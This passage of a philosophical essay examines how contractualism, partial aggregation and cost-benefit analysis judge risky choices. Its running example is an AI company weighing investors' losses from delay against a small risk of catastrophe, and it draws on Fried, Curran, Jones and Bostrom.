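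Fried's two descriptions of the vaccine are less interchangeable than she suggests. If the deaths are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000. If instead the whole batch has a one in a million chance of being lethal, the expected number of deaths is still ten, but almost certainly nobody will die. Counting more people together therefore doesn't make a catastrophe certain. Counting more releases eventually does, but at a risk of 1 in 100,000 per release, it would take about 69,000 releases to make a catastrophe as likely as not.

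Certainty also depends on when people assess the risk. Fried illustrates this with two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm. In Ambulance I, a town decides whether to let its ambulances speed, which will save five patients for every pedestrian killed. Kamm thinks the town may allow it. In Ambulance II, the town also commits in advance to forbidding drivers from braking for a pedestrian if five patients would die as a result. Kamm thinks this is wrong, because the driver would be killing the pedestrian at a time when taking the risk is no longer in the pedestrian's interest. Lenman agrees, arguing that a policy has to be acceptable to each person at every time.

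Fried points out that in both cases the town foresees deaths and doesn't want them. If the policy in Ambulance I covered the whole United States, some deaths would be certain there too. She suspects that people react differently to the two cases because it is horrifying to watch an identifiable person die when someone could prevent it. She takes this feeling seriously, since a government can't rely on a policy that everyone will refuse to carry out, but she doubts that the feeling reveals a moral difference.

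Fried is right that certainty doesn't separate the two cases. But before anyone gets into an ambulance, speeding improves everyone's chances. Once the pedestrian is in the road, her interests conflict with the patients', so the assumption of evenly spread gains and losses is false. A contractualist can object to the second policy for that reason, without claiming that the pedestrian's death is certain. They could object similarly if an AI company promised its customers never to shut down a system, even one that had started killing people.

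Fried thinks the distinction between certain and uncertain harm would be of little use even if it could be defended, because people nearly always have to act before they know who will suffer. Cost-benefit analysis would therefore govern almost all risky activity, leaving contractualism to cover hypothetical cases such as runaway trolleys and trapped technicians. In *What does matter?*, a review essay on Derek Parfit's *On What Matters*, Fried (2012) concludes that principles that don't address risk have "at best marginal significance".

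### When the returns go to investors

In the original version of the running example, only 0.1% of the exposed people are investors, so gains and losses are spread unevenly. Cost-benefit analysis and ex ante contractualism disagree sharply in this case.

| Method | Gain from release | Cost of release | Wait if p is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-benefit analysis | $2 billion in total | 100 million × p × $14.2 million | About 1 in 710,000 |
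| Strongest complaint, ex ante | $20,000 for one investor | p × $14.2 million for one exposed person | About 1 in 710 |

So contractualism doesn't return to adding up costs and benefits here, although Fried's argument would lead us to expect it to, and this leaves the exposed people worse off. There are a thousand of them for every investor, so a method that ignores numbers permits a risk a thousand times as large as a method that adds up costs and benefits would.

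Fried discusses cases in which an activity's expected benefits and burdens fall unevenly, such as the Amish farmer under the flight path and a poor town she calls Poorville. Putting a toxic waste dump in Poorville may be the best choice overall, because it would lower land values less there than in a richer town. But the residents would bear most of the risk and get at most an ordinary share of the benefits. She thinks they could reasonably object that this is unfair.

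The wider public could pay the residents to accept the dump, but the residents may not want it at any price. The public could also give them a stronger say in the decision, perhaps including a veto. Fried thinks a veto may be right if the expected harm to the residents is severe and society can bear the consequences of respecting their decision. She thinks ex ante views that protect people in this way are the only clearly workable alternative to ordinary aggregation that contractualists have offered.

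But she doubts that they will apply it often. Many public works concentrate their costs on some group, and if each of these groups had a veto, gridlock would return. If the groups got extra votes instead, somebody would have to decide how many, and the majority could still sacrifice them. Most accidents have unequal outcomes, but everyone's prospects are roughly equal beforehand, so there is no such group to protect.

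People who lose from one project may gain from another, so Fried thinks it is hard to justify assessing each risk separately instead of combining a person's expected gains and losses across many activities. A company could use this argument to defend an early release, much as an airline could use it to answer the Amish farmer's objection to flights, but Fried expects many contractualists to resist it when one of the risks is death. After a catastrophe, nobody would be left to receive the gains from the other activities.

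It isn't clear that an early release satisfies Fried's conditions for a veto. Society could probably bear a few months' delay. But at a risk of 1 in 100,000, each exposed person's expected loss is only $142, and Fried calls the Amish farmer's expected loss trivial. The harm would be severe if it happened, but counting it without discounting for its probability would mean returning to the ex post view.

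In Poorville, a veto protects a minority from the majority. The people who lose from the release are the overwhelming majority, so a cost-benefit analyst will often side with them even without a veto. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 and delay costs each investor $20,000, a veto would change the result only if there were more than about 710,000 investors.

Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, replies to Fried by defending objections of this kind. He accepts that the ex ante view agrees with cost-benefit analysis when everyone is in a similar position. In his example, pollution gives each of a million people a 1 in 500,000 chance of fatal cancer. Two of them will probably die, but if each person expects to gain more than she loses, nobody can reasonably object. Gas drilling near his home would be different because he would bear some of the risk, but his land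 is too small for a drilling company to pay him for it. He thinks he could reject the drilling even if the total gains were larger than the losses.

His general rule is that governments should allow risky activities only if no one's expected losses exceed their expected gains. Anyone who owns no shares and would not otherwise benefit from an early release could therefore reject it, however small p is. Investors could not veto a delay in the same way, because the rule only protects people from being made worse off by the risky activity. The rule gives investors' forgone returns much less weight than the usual contractualist comparison does.

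Morgan-Knapp admits that hardly any industry could satisfy this rule, and that he himself would be worse off if all energy extraction stopped. He considers the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's suggestion that we judge whole social practices of risk-taking instead, but finds it too vague about what makes a practice just. The rule is easier to accept when it delays a release by a few months than when it bans an industry, though companies would face many such delays if every release needed everyone's approval.

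### What makes a precaution reasonable

In 1998 Scanlon held that people may carry out useful but dangerous projects if they take reasonable precautions. Fried suspects that deciding which precautions are reasonable requires a cost-benefit calculation.

Fried imagines a city that wants to build a stadium. About 100,000 people a year would attend games, and each would get $100 worth of enjoyment, for a total of $10 million a year. Building the stadium would endanger passers-by. The table gives her figures for safety spending and the cost of each further death prevented.

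| Safety spending | Expected deaths | Cost per further death prevented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 4 | |
| $10 million | 2 | $4.5 million |
| $50 billion | 1 | $49.99 billion |

A strict ex post view forbids the stadium, because no amount of money would bring the expected deaths to zero. If "reasonable" means doing everything possible to save lives, the city would have to spend $50 billion, so it will never build the stadium. An analyst who values a life at $14.2 million would spend $10 million and no more. Contractualists presumably want some limit on spending too, but Fried says the city can't work out that limit from their usual phrases, such as not being negligent or giving people what they are due.

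Scanlon argues that builders owe their workers the same level of safety on a house for one family as on a public bridge, and he thinks aggregation implies otherwise. Fried replies that he has misunderstood cost-benefit analysis. In her view, a project's benefits help determine whether it is worth doing, but the right amount of safety then depends only on what the next precaution costs and how many lives it saves. A cost-benefit analyst would therefore also protect both groups of workers equally, provided the same precautions cost the same and save as many lives on each project.

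If 50 million taxpayers shared a $50 billion bill for preventing a death, each would pay $1,000, and losing $1,000 is less serious than dying. It's hard to explain what is wrong with the spending without adding up the payments.

An ex ante contractualist can set a limit without adding up costs and benefits across people, but the limit then depends, oddly, on how many people share the cost. Suppose a million people will walk past the site. Raising the safety budget from $1 million to $10 million reduces each person's risk by two in a million, which is worth $28.40 to each of them. If 50 million taxpayers share the extra $9 million, each pays 18 cents and the precaution is reasonable. If one builder has to pay it all, his complaint is much stronger than any passer-by's and the precaution is unreasonable, even though it would still save two lives for $9 million.

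Even if Fried is right, contractualism could still protect the public. In the running example, delay costs investors $2 million for each death prevented, which is less than the stadium's second level of safety costs. If reasonable precautions are the ones a cost-benefit analyst would choose, the company has to delay release. But if the risk were a tenth as large, each death prevented would cost $20 million and the analyst would recommend release.

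The legal scholar Gregory Keating proposes great precaution against severe and irreparable injuries and cost-benefit analysis for lesser harms. Fried replies that almost any activity could kill someone, so if we ignore probabilities, nearly everything requires great precaution. Raising the threshold from death to mass death would exclude ordinary accidents, but someone would still have to decide how likely mass death must be before great precaution is required. Companies that set their own safety thresholds face the same problem.

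There may be no exact answer. Scanlon wrote in 2025 that facts about reasons may not be fully determinate, in which case some moral questions have no definite answer. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a formula from him, but a contractualist should at least be able to say whether $11 million is too little for the stadium and $49 billion too much, and why.

### Replies from Lenman, James and Kumar

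Lenman tries to avoid choosing between judging by outcomes (the ex post view) and judging by prospects (the ex ante view). He thinks the first is too cautious and the second is uncomfortably close to utilitarianism, so he asks people to consider each case from both points of view. He applies this to Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. The driver must be able to justify his conduct to the grieving parents, but they must allow for what he could have known at the time.

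Fried doesn't think this position is stable. If the parents may complain only when the driving was careless given what the driver knew, their knowledge of the outcome makes no difference and Lenman has accepted the ex ante view. If the child's death can make careful driving wrong, no driver can tell beforehand whether he is acting rightly. Lenman concludes that the driver was not at fault, so in practice Lenman judges the driving by its prospects, not its outcome.

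James raises a similar difficulty. Agents bear a burden when they have to keep finding out about risks and give up opportunities because of them, but this burden will hardly ever outweigh somebody's actual death. James therefore openly accepts the ex ante view, and denies that it leads to what he calls "bad aggregation". He thinks public bodies may use cost-benefit rules if everyone can expect to benefit from them and nobody can reasonably complain about the risks she faces. They would then be adding up costs and benefits to carry out a policy they can justify to each person.

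James's account also suggests why Scanlon would rescue Jones from the transmitter room but allow a company to build transmission towers that will probably injure some workers. Fried thinks Scanlon must be relying on the difference between certain and uncertain harm. For James, whether the workers accepted the risk may matter more. The builders know the dangers of the work, while Jones either had a freak accident or had no adequate alternative to his job.

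Under James's conditions, the company can't defend an early release by pointing to its total benefits, because people without shares didn't accept the risk and, in the running example, get nothing for bearing it. James also suggests that a forgone benefit should count against a principle only where people have good reason to treat it as a burden. That could greatly weaken the investors' complaint, but he would have to explain why missing a return doesn't count when missing a rescue does. He accepts that this kind of contractualism relies heavily on judgement, but replies that cost-benefit analysis needs moral judgement too.

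James relies on such judgement in Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's minefield case, where one villager can protect a hundred labourers by catching pneumonia. He suggests treating this as an easy rescue, so that she must help and the labourers' complaints aren't discounted to 1%. This gives the right answer, but people exposed to a risk of catastrophe could ask for the same treatment. James describes the labourers' chance of death as substantial, so he may refuse the exposed people because theirs is not, if p is 1 in 100,000. He would then need to say how large a chance must be to count as substantial.

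Rahul Kumar has also accepted the ex ante view. In 1999 he proposed counting certain harms in full, but added that people's reasons must be "impartially justifiable". Fried takes this to mean that someone can appeal only to how a principle changes an average person's chances. If so, she says, the requirement leads back to aggregation, though she isn't sure he intended this. James reports that Kumar later defended a fully ex ante version in an unpublished paper.

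*Risking Future Generations* (Kumar 2018) uses Scanlon's theory to explain how a policy that endangers people in the distant future can wrong them. Fried had argued that such people fare badly if contractualists count harms that are sure to happen in full and discount uncertain ones. Any particular future person is very unlikely to be harmed by what people do now, so that person's complaint shrinks to almost nothing, while people alive today usually know much better what they stand to lose.

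In *Facing Up to Scarcity* (2020), Fried extends her criticism to other theories that reject aggregation, including those of Kant's and John Rawls's followers. The book contains ten revised articles and three new chapters, according to Vallentyne's review. Donohue, who also reviewed the book, agrees with Fried that philosophers have paid far too little attention to scarcity.

In the chapter *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, Fried responds to the ex ante contractualists. She accepts that they have removed a paradox from Scanlon's original theory, which made an act's wrongness depend on how it turned out. But they still let the strongest single complaint decide whether an act is wrong, and she thinks this creates equally serious problems and limits the theory to artificial cases that rarely arise in real life.

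## Whether many complaints can be combined

Fried suspects contractualists of adding up costs and benefits under another name. Some contractualists now openly combine complaints, within limits. When a company releases an AI system early, the investors and the people exposed to the risk are both numerous, so it isn't obvious which group combining complaints would help.

### Ten million small losses and one death

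Suppose, setting risk aside for now, that delaying a release would cost each of ten million savers $300, while releasing now would certainly kill one publicly identified person. Delay would cost the savers $3 billion in total. A cost-benefit analyst who values a death at $14.2 million would choose release, because at that value $3 billion is equivalent to about 211 deaths.

Strict pairwise comparison allows no aggregation, so the savers would lose even if there were ten billion of them, because none has a complaint nearly as strong as a complaint against death. John Taurek went so far in rejecting aggregation that he denied rescuers have to save five people rather than one.

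Scanlon and Frances Kamm avoid that conclusion by letting numbers break ties. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation), by Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author, explains Scanlon's reasoning. If rescuers can save either one person or two others, and they save the one or toss a coin, the extra person can complain that they acted as if he weren't there. This reasoning doesn't add complaints together. It doesn't help the savers, because their complaints about lost money are not equal to the dying person's.

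Partial aggregation goes further. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) sets out the best-known version, Alex Voorhoeve's. The harm a person would suffer determines the strength of their complaint. A complaint is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest individual complaint on the other side. The right act satisfies the greatest total of relevant complaints, weighted by strength. So sparing enough people from losing their legs can matter more than saving one life, but sparing people from headaches can't, however many there are.

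Voorhoeve's test for relevance depends on which losses a person may refuse to bear to save a stranger. She may refuse to give up her legs, but she may not refuse to put up with a headache. Presumably a saver may not refuse to pay $300 to save the person who is about to die, so she can't raise that loss as a complaint against saving him. The same is true of every other saver, so their losses give them no complaints to combine.

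The answer may change when the losses are larger. It's doubtful that an employee who would lose $50,000 has to give it up to save a stranger. If she doesn't, her complaint counts, and ten million people like her would together lose $500 billion. Partial aggregation could then permit letting the one person die, which tie-breaking never would.

Fischer and his co-author think tie-breaking itself leads to some aggregation. In their example, you can save either Nora from death or one or more other people from paraplegia. If there is one other person, you should save Nora. If there are two and you still simply save Nora, the second can complain that his presence made no difference. So you should do something slightly more favourable to the larger group, such as holding a lottery weighted towards Nora. As the group grows, you eventually have to save it instead of Nora.

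This is less convincing than the original argument. In a tie, the extra person's complaint is as strong as anyone's, and nothing else settles the matter. In Nora's case, you have already compared the second person's complaint with hers and found it weaker, which is how contractualists are supposed to take account of him. The argument would also apply to paper cuts, so Rethink Priorities has to add Kamm's idea that some losses are too trivial to count against a death.

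### When the death is only a risk

On the ex ante view, a person exposed to a one-in-a-million risk has a complaint worth $14.20. Losses far too small to be weighed against a death can easily be weighed against a complaint of that size. To see what partial aggregation then implies, suppose a complaint counts only if it is at least a tenth (an invented figure) as strong as the strongest complaint on the other side. Suppose also that there are ten million investors and that all eight billion people in the world are exposed.

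| Each investor's loss | Whose complaints count | Investors' total | Public's total | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | The public's | Not counted | $113.6 billion | Wait |
| $10 | Both | $100 million | $113.6 billion | Wait |
| $100 | Both | $1 billion | $113.6 billion | Wait |
| $300 | The investors' | $3 billion | Not counted | Release |

When each investor loses between $1.42 and $142, both sides' complaints count, and the method is the same as cost-benefit analysis. If only one person were exposed, the investors' total would easily outweigh that person's complaint in the second and third rows. Above $142, the public's complaints are too weak to count, and a single investor who would lose $143 could outweigh eight billion people. Partial aggregation is meant to stop many trivial complaints from outweighing serious ones, but here it treats the risk of death as trivial.

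This happens because we discount the death by its probability before deciding which complaints are relevant. We could instead compare the undiscounted harms, death and a $300 loss, and discount afterwards. But then the investors' losses could not count against even the tiniest risk of death to one person. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, rejects this order because a minute risk to one islander would then be enough to forbid a new flight path.

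In Victor Tadros's form of partial aggregation, a complaint's relevance depends on the particular complaint it is weighed against, rather than on the strongest complaint in the whole case. That wouldn't help the public in the last row, because a $14.20 complaint would still be too weak to count against a $300 one.

In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar considers a version of limited aggregation that judges relevance by the harms people would actually suffer, but uses probabilities to decide whether someone would have to make a sacrifice. In his example, one person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying and many others will probably get a headache. Headaches are irrelevant to a death, so the person at risk has a claim. But nobody has to suffer a headache to spare a stranger a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, so the others have claims too, and enough of these can together outweigh the claim of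 the person at risk.

Lazar also adds up the expected deaths on the other side when he asks what someone must give up. In the running example, letting an investor keep her $20,000 would mean 1,000 expected deaths. Presumably she must give up the money, in which case neither she nor any other investor has a claim. The company then has to wait, however many investors there are.

Francis solves this by separating two kinds of strength. Whether a complaint stays relevant depends on how bad the harm would be if it happened. Whether it can exclude other complaints, and how much it adds to the total, depend on the expected loss. A one-in-a-million risk of death therefore always stays relevant, but it can exclude only losses much smaller than its expected loss of $14.20. In the table's last row, both sides count, and the public's $113.6 billion outweighs the investors' $3 billion.

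This verdict is more plausible, but it brings the view close to cost-benefit analysis when risks are small. In the running example, the company should wait if there are 100,000 investors but may release if there are a million. Contractualists wanted to avoid this dependence on numbers. Francis's view differs from the analyst's only when somebody faces a large risk. At a risk of 1 in 100, a complaint against death is worth $142,000 and would exclude any loss below $14,200 on the invented threshold.

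### Small risks in a series

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no form of partial aggregation can be adequate. His argument concerns repeated risky choices. An invented case in the style of Lazar's illustrates the difficulty. A regulator must decide whether to approve 100,000 products. Each product exposes a different tester to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and delaying it would cost each of a hundred savers $300.

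Each product looks acceptable on its own. The tester's complaint is worth $142, and each of the hundred savers has a complaint worth $300. But approving all the products brings one expected death and a 63% chance that at least one tester dies. Forbidding them all would cause ten million losses of $300, and no number of such losses was supposed to outweigh a death. If the regulator judges the whole series by its likely outcome, she has to forbid it, although she may approve each product when she judges it alone.

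She can avoid the inconsistency by considering only each tester's prospects, which are the same whether she approves one product or all of them. She may then approve the whole series. But this lets losses of $300 outweigh a death that will probably happen, even though the same losses couldn't outweigh the death of a person she could name. Francis reports that Horton finds it bizarre to give identified lives absolute priority over trivial harms and then prefer preventing trivial harms to saving unidentified lives.

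Francis replies that people do react differently to the two kinds of death. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, on one estimate, and in-flight entertainment systems make up between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year. It's far from obvious that production should stop. That demand would be more plausible if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy.

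The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but few passengers have ever considered how many people die from the pollution caused by the screen in front of them. They might not tolerate that pollution if they had.

Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, argues that Horton's problem isn't specific to risk, because the same conflict arises when everyone knows the outcomes. He thinks the conflict is between partial aggregation and certain principles about choices made over time, and he rejects those principles. Lazar mentions a related defence, on which a series of acts can be permissible because each act is, even though a single act with the same overall risk would be wrong. He finds this implausible. The defence would also give a company a reason to split one dangerous release into many small ones.

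Lazar prefers to combine the two ways of looking at risk. He compares the risk each person faces with the total harm that others can expect, and asks whether that person would be morally required to bear the risk to prevent the harm. In his example, one terrorist attack threatens a subway station and another an airport lounge. More people are at risk in the subway, but each is less likely to be hurt, and the expected number of deaths is the same. He thinks a rescuer would be required to take the same risk to stop either attack.

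Lazar offers this as a first attempt, and it may not settle the early release case. An investor can't insist on her $20,000 if that means 1,000 expected deaths, but perhaps an exposed person also can't insist on avoiding a 1 in 100,000 risk if that would cost investors $2 billion. If neither side has a claim, Lazar's rule for cases without risk is to go by total well-being, and the decision again depends on the analyst's sum.

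Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, thinks we should not use one model of risk for every case. He uses the ex ante model when people's claims do not conflict before the outcome is known, because people whose claims might conflict afterward have a duty to waive them for the sake of others. A vaccine that is a good bet for every child is plausibly such a case, but the early release is not, because the people exposed to the risk get no benefit that would give them a duty to waive their claims.

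### One person exposed, or eight billion

Strict pairwise comparison gives the same result whether a release endangers one volunteer or everyone alive, provided each person's risk is the same. Tie-breaking changes this only when the complaints are exactly equal. If an exposed person's complaint is worth $142 and an investor would lose $142, the larger group wins. If the investor would lose $143, the size of the public makes no difference. Treating nearly equal complaints as tied would not change the result in the running example, because the investor's loss is about 140 times the value of an exposed person's complaint.

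Lazar shows how bad the results can be when lives are at stake on both sides. One person has a 1 in 2 chance of dying, and each member of a large group has a 1 in 10 million chance. The ex ante rule saves the one person even if the group has five billion members, 500 of whom can be expected to die. In Francis's version, a lottery is certain to kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers unless someone stops it, and stopping it means leaving one Californian to die. The ex ante rule saves the Californian.

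Steuwer defends verdicts like these partly by arguing that rejecting them leads to circular preferences. Francis replies that partial aggregation already leads to circular preferences, even when no risk is involved. On that view, saving enough legs is better than saving a life, saving enough fingers is better than saving those legs, and preventing enough headaches is better than saving those fingers, yet saving the life is better than preventing any number of headaches. This weakens Steuwer's objection, but it doesn't count in favor of partial aggregation.

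Frick responded by letting general well-being override individual complaints when enough lives are at stake, as in his example of a mine with a thousand workers. Lazar objects that enough headaches would then override a life too. Francis adds that a principle of well-being limited to serious harms would already look like a full theory of partial aggregation, so the ex ante rule would add little.

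On the ex post view, the number of people exposed can matter because exposing more people makes it more likely that somebody will die. Francis argues that this creates a strong complaint that belongs to nobody. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. There is a 99% chance that somebody will die, and you can stop the lottery only by letting 99 million other people break a finger. If Bill were the only person with a ticket, it would be fine to save the fingers, because his risk is only 1 in 100 million. Giving tickets to strangers doesn't change his risk, so it shouldn't strengthen his complaint. The same is true of every other ticket holder, and nobody else could have a complaint against the 99% risk of a death.

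Michael Otsuka answers that whoever dies will be a real person, not a statistical fiction. That is true, but before the draw that person is in the same position as Bill. An ex post contractualist has to say either that her complaint grows when strangers join the lottery or that a complaint can exist before it belongs to anyone in particular.

This dispute doesn't matter much for an all-or-nothing catastrophe, because the ex post complaint is then the same however many people are exposed. Anyone who thinks it matters that eight billion people are exposed rather than one has to combine those people's complaints or appeal to something besides complaints.

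### Curran on catastrophic risk

Curran applies these theories to longtermism, the view that we should often do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the very far future. In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients' lives. Or he can fund AI security research in a country of 100 million people, where there is a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone there. The research would halve that chance, saving 50 lives on average.

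Curran argues that both the ex ante and ex post views imply that Arthur should treat the patients, with or without partial aggregation. On the ex ante view, each patient's complaint against going untreated is nearly as strong as a full complaint against death, while each citizen's is only one two-millionth as strong. On the ex post view, each citizen's complaint is just as weak, because the risk is fully correlated. If the risks were independent, Arthur could expect the research to save about 50 people, and an ex post contractualist could favour it.

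Curran argues that partial aggregation doesn't help. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road, and he is morally required to cross despite a tiny risk of being killed. Curran concludes that a tiny risk of death is irrelevant when compared with a near-certain death, so Arthur can't add up the citizens' complaints. Francis disagrees. If a one-in-10,000 chance of death for each of eight million New Yorkers competes with certain death for a hundred Texans, he thinks we should save the New Yorkers, and that this wouldn't disrespect the Texans.

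Even if Curran is right about Harry, her test may be more favorable to the public when the competing complaint is about money. Harry must take a small risk of death to save a child, but it is much less clear that he must take that risk to save a stranger from losing $20,000 on an investment. If he need not, the public's complaints are relevant to the investors' and can be added up, even though they looked too weak to count when compared in dollars.

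This is one reason not to apply Curran's result directly to the company. Another is that Arthur didn't create the risk. If he treats the patients, he withholds help against a danger that already exists, whereas a company that releases its system early creates the danger. Most people think causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it, and Fischer and his co-author treat the distinction as at least potentially important.

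But if the distinction only strengthens the exposed person's complaint by some factor, that factor has to be very large. To match a $20,000 loss in a strict pairwise comparison, it would have to be about 140 at a risk of 1 in 100,000, and about 1,400 at 1 in a million. An absolute ban on creating risks would protect the exposed person, but it would bring back moral gridlock. A contractualist who relies on the distinction needs something between the two, and Curran's argument doesn't supply it.

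Curran acknowledges that readers may take her result as an argument against contractualism. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she gives the example of a city of ten million people under a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. The government can either protect the city or pay for one patient's treatment. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average, but both versions of contractualism seem to favour treating the patient.

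She suggests that an ex post contractualist could defend a whole programme of protection against natural disasters, because it will very probably save somebody. The defence is weaker if the programme has only a 70% chance of saving anyone, since an undiscounted complaint against death still outweighs one discounted by 30%. The defence also justifies useless projects if they are part of a useful programme.

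Curran then distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. Engineers know how to protect people from earthquakes and are unsure only whether an earthquake will come. People trying to influence the far future don't know whether anything they do will work. A safety delay at an AI company could be of either kind. If the tests reliably find dangerous flaws, the delay resembles earthquake protection, and its chance of saving lives rises as companies apply it to more systems. If nobody knows whether the tests find the flaws that matter, adding more tests strengthens the public's complaint much less.

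### Present aid and the risk of extinction

Fischer and his co-author reach a similar conclusion by a different route, relying on the ex ante view. They argue that contractualists should prefer giving to charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation over trying to prevent human extinction:

1. Preventing a few grave and certain harms takes priority over preventing many tiny ones.
2. Large risks of a harm relate to tiny risks of the same harm in the same way. If Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance, you should probably save Amy, although two of the others can be expected to die.
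3. Bednets reduce particular people's risk of death by much more than work against extinction does.

The third step depends on the figures. Rethink Priorities cites Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the largest man-made threat other than AI, and suggests that a project might remove one ten-thousandth of such a risk. This would lower each person's chance of death by 1 in 300,000. Fischer and his co-author concede that work on AI risk would take priority if the danger to people now alive were high enough and the work effective enough. With Amodei's lower figure of 10%, the same proportional reduction would lower each person's chance of death by 1 in 100,000. That is still small, but a project that removed a hundredth of the risk would lower it by 1 in 1,000.

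Critics reply that the ex ante view is to blame, because the reasoning that favours bednets over preventing extinction also favours one identified patient over bednets. Suppose a thousand nets would each cut a child's risk of death by 1 in 200, saving five children on average, and the same money would certainly save one patient. The patient has by far the strongest complaint, so the ex ante view favours treating her. Many people who give to malaria charities would find that unacceptable, and Francis takes a more extreme case of this kind to refute the view.

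Curran gives people in the distant future the same status as people alive now and assumes they have the same kind of complaints. She says their complaints are weak in these arguments only because we have so little influence over what happens to them. She also assumes that the number of future people stays the same. That assumption fails for extinction, because most of the people it affects would never exist.

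Scanlon's requirement that complaints be personal seems to leave such people with none, because a principle can burden someone only if they have a life it could make worse. Kumar's account of how we can wrong future generations doesn't obviously help, since it concerns people who will live with the consequences of what we do. A catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would leave survivors and their descendants with serious complaints for centuries, whereas if it killed everyone, the only complaints would come from people alive at the time.

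Fischer and his co-author are more generous and allow merely possible people to have claims, discounted by the chance that they will ever exist. But that chance is tiny. They estimate that a man produces 2 trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has 350,000 eggs, which gives 700 quadrillion possible combinations for a single couple. Even if the couple were certain to have a child, any particular possible child would have almost no chance of being born. Under pairwise comparison, a claim that weak makes no practical difference.

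Once complaints can be added up, it matters a great deal whether future people count. Curran cites a conservative estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that at least 100 trillion people are still to come. Removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be worth 100 million lives on average if all of them counted in the ordinary way, and 8,000 if none did. In the first case, the investors' losses would matter very little by comparison.

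A contractualist who thinks it would be terrible for humanity to end would have to appeal to some other part of morality. The company could then appeal to impersonal reasons too, such as the value of faster progress.

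## When the people exposed to the risk also stand to gain

The company may not need impersonal reasons if faster progress would benefit the exposed people themselves. So far, the neighbour with no shares has had only the risk. But if the system led to cures for diseases she is likely to get, the early release would be a shared-benefit risk, like Frick's risky vaccine. This is the company's best defence, and it doesn't require adding up anything across people:

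1. Each exposed person can expect to gain more from the release than she can expect to lose.
2. No available alternative would give any of them better prospects.
3. Nobody can reasonably object to a principle that gives her the best prospects available.
4. So nobody can reasonably object to the release.

An ex post contractualist would deny that good prospects rule out an objection, at least when somebody is sure to be harmed. An ex ante contractualist accepts that they do, a claim close to the ex ante Pareto principle, so for them the argument depends mainly on what people's prospects really are.

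### Riches against the risk of extinction

In the 2023 working paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, each year of using a powerful AI raises everyone's consumption by about 10% and carries a small chance of killing everyone. Everyone in the model is alike, so the best choice for society is also the best choice for each person.

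The rule is to keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, divided by a year's consumption, equals the annual growth rate divided by the annual risk. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. If growth is 10% a year and the risk is 1% a year, using the AI is worthwhile until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

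How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's, and it reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. Reaching that level takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 1.57. People should then stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk of extinction.

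If the risk is 2% a year, growth divided by risk is only 5, and the average American should never accept the AI. But for someone who lives on half the average, a year of life is worth only 2.5 times her consumption when gamma is 2. By the same formula, she should accept the AI for about five years, with a total risk of about 10%. So the same project can be in a poorer person's interest and against a richer person's.

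In his other model, people take the whole risk at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and mortality may also fall by half. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| Gamma | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
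| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life accounts for most of the rise in the cutoff once gamma is 2 or more. When gamma is 2, even infinite consumption overnight would raise the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because the model limits how much good money can do anyone but sets no such limit on extra years.

Jones also finds that a risk of more than 90% can be worth taking if society gives the future more weight and AI halves mortality. The company can't use that figure. For one person who values all her future years equally, halving her mortality justifies a risk of only about 50%. The rest comes from counting people not yet born, whose existence doesn't benefit her.

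### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases the case for building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, mainly on longer life. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone now alive will die within a few decades anyway. He thinks this comparison is better than the one other writers have made to Russian roulette.

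Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence works, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the risk of failure, so the break-even risk is about 97%. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a risk that high. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, and he goes on to consider more complicated models.

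The 97% figure depends heavily on how good success would be and how bad failure would be. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. Failure could also be worse than death. One commenter in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong suggests that a few powerful people might use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the 1,400 years following success would be good, the break-even risk would be about 49%.

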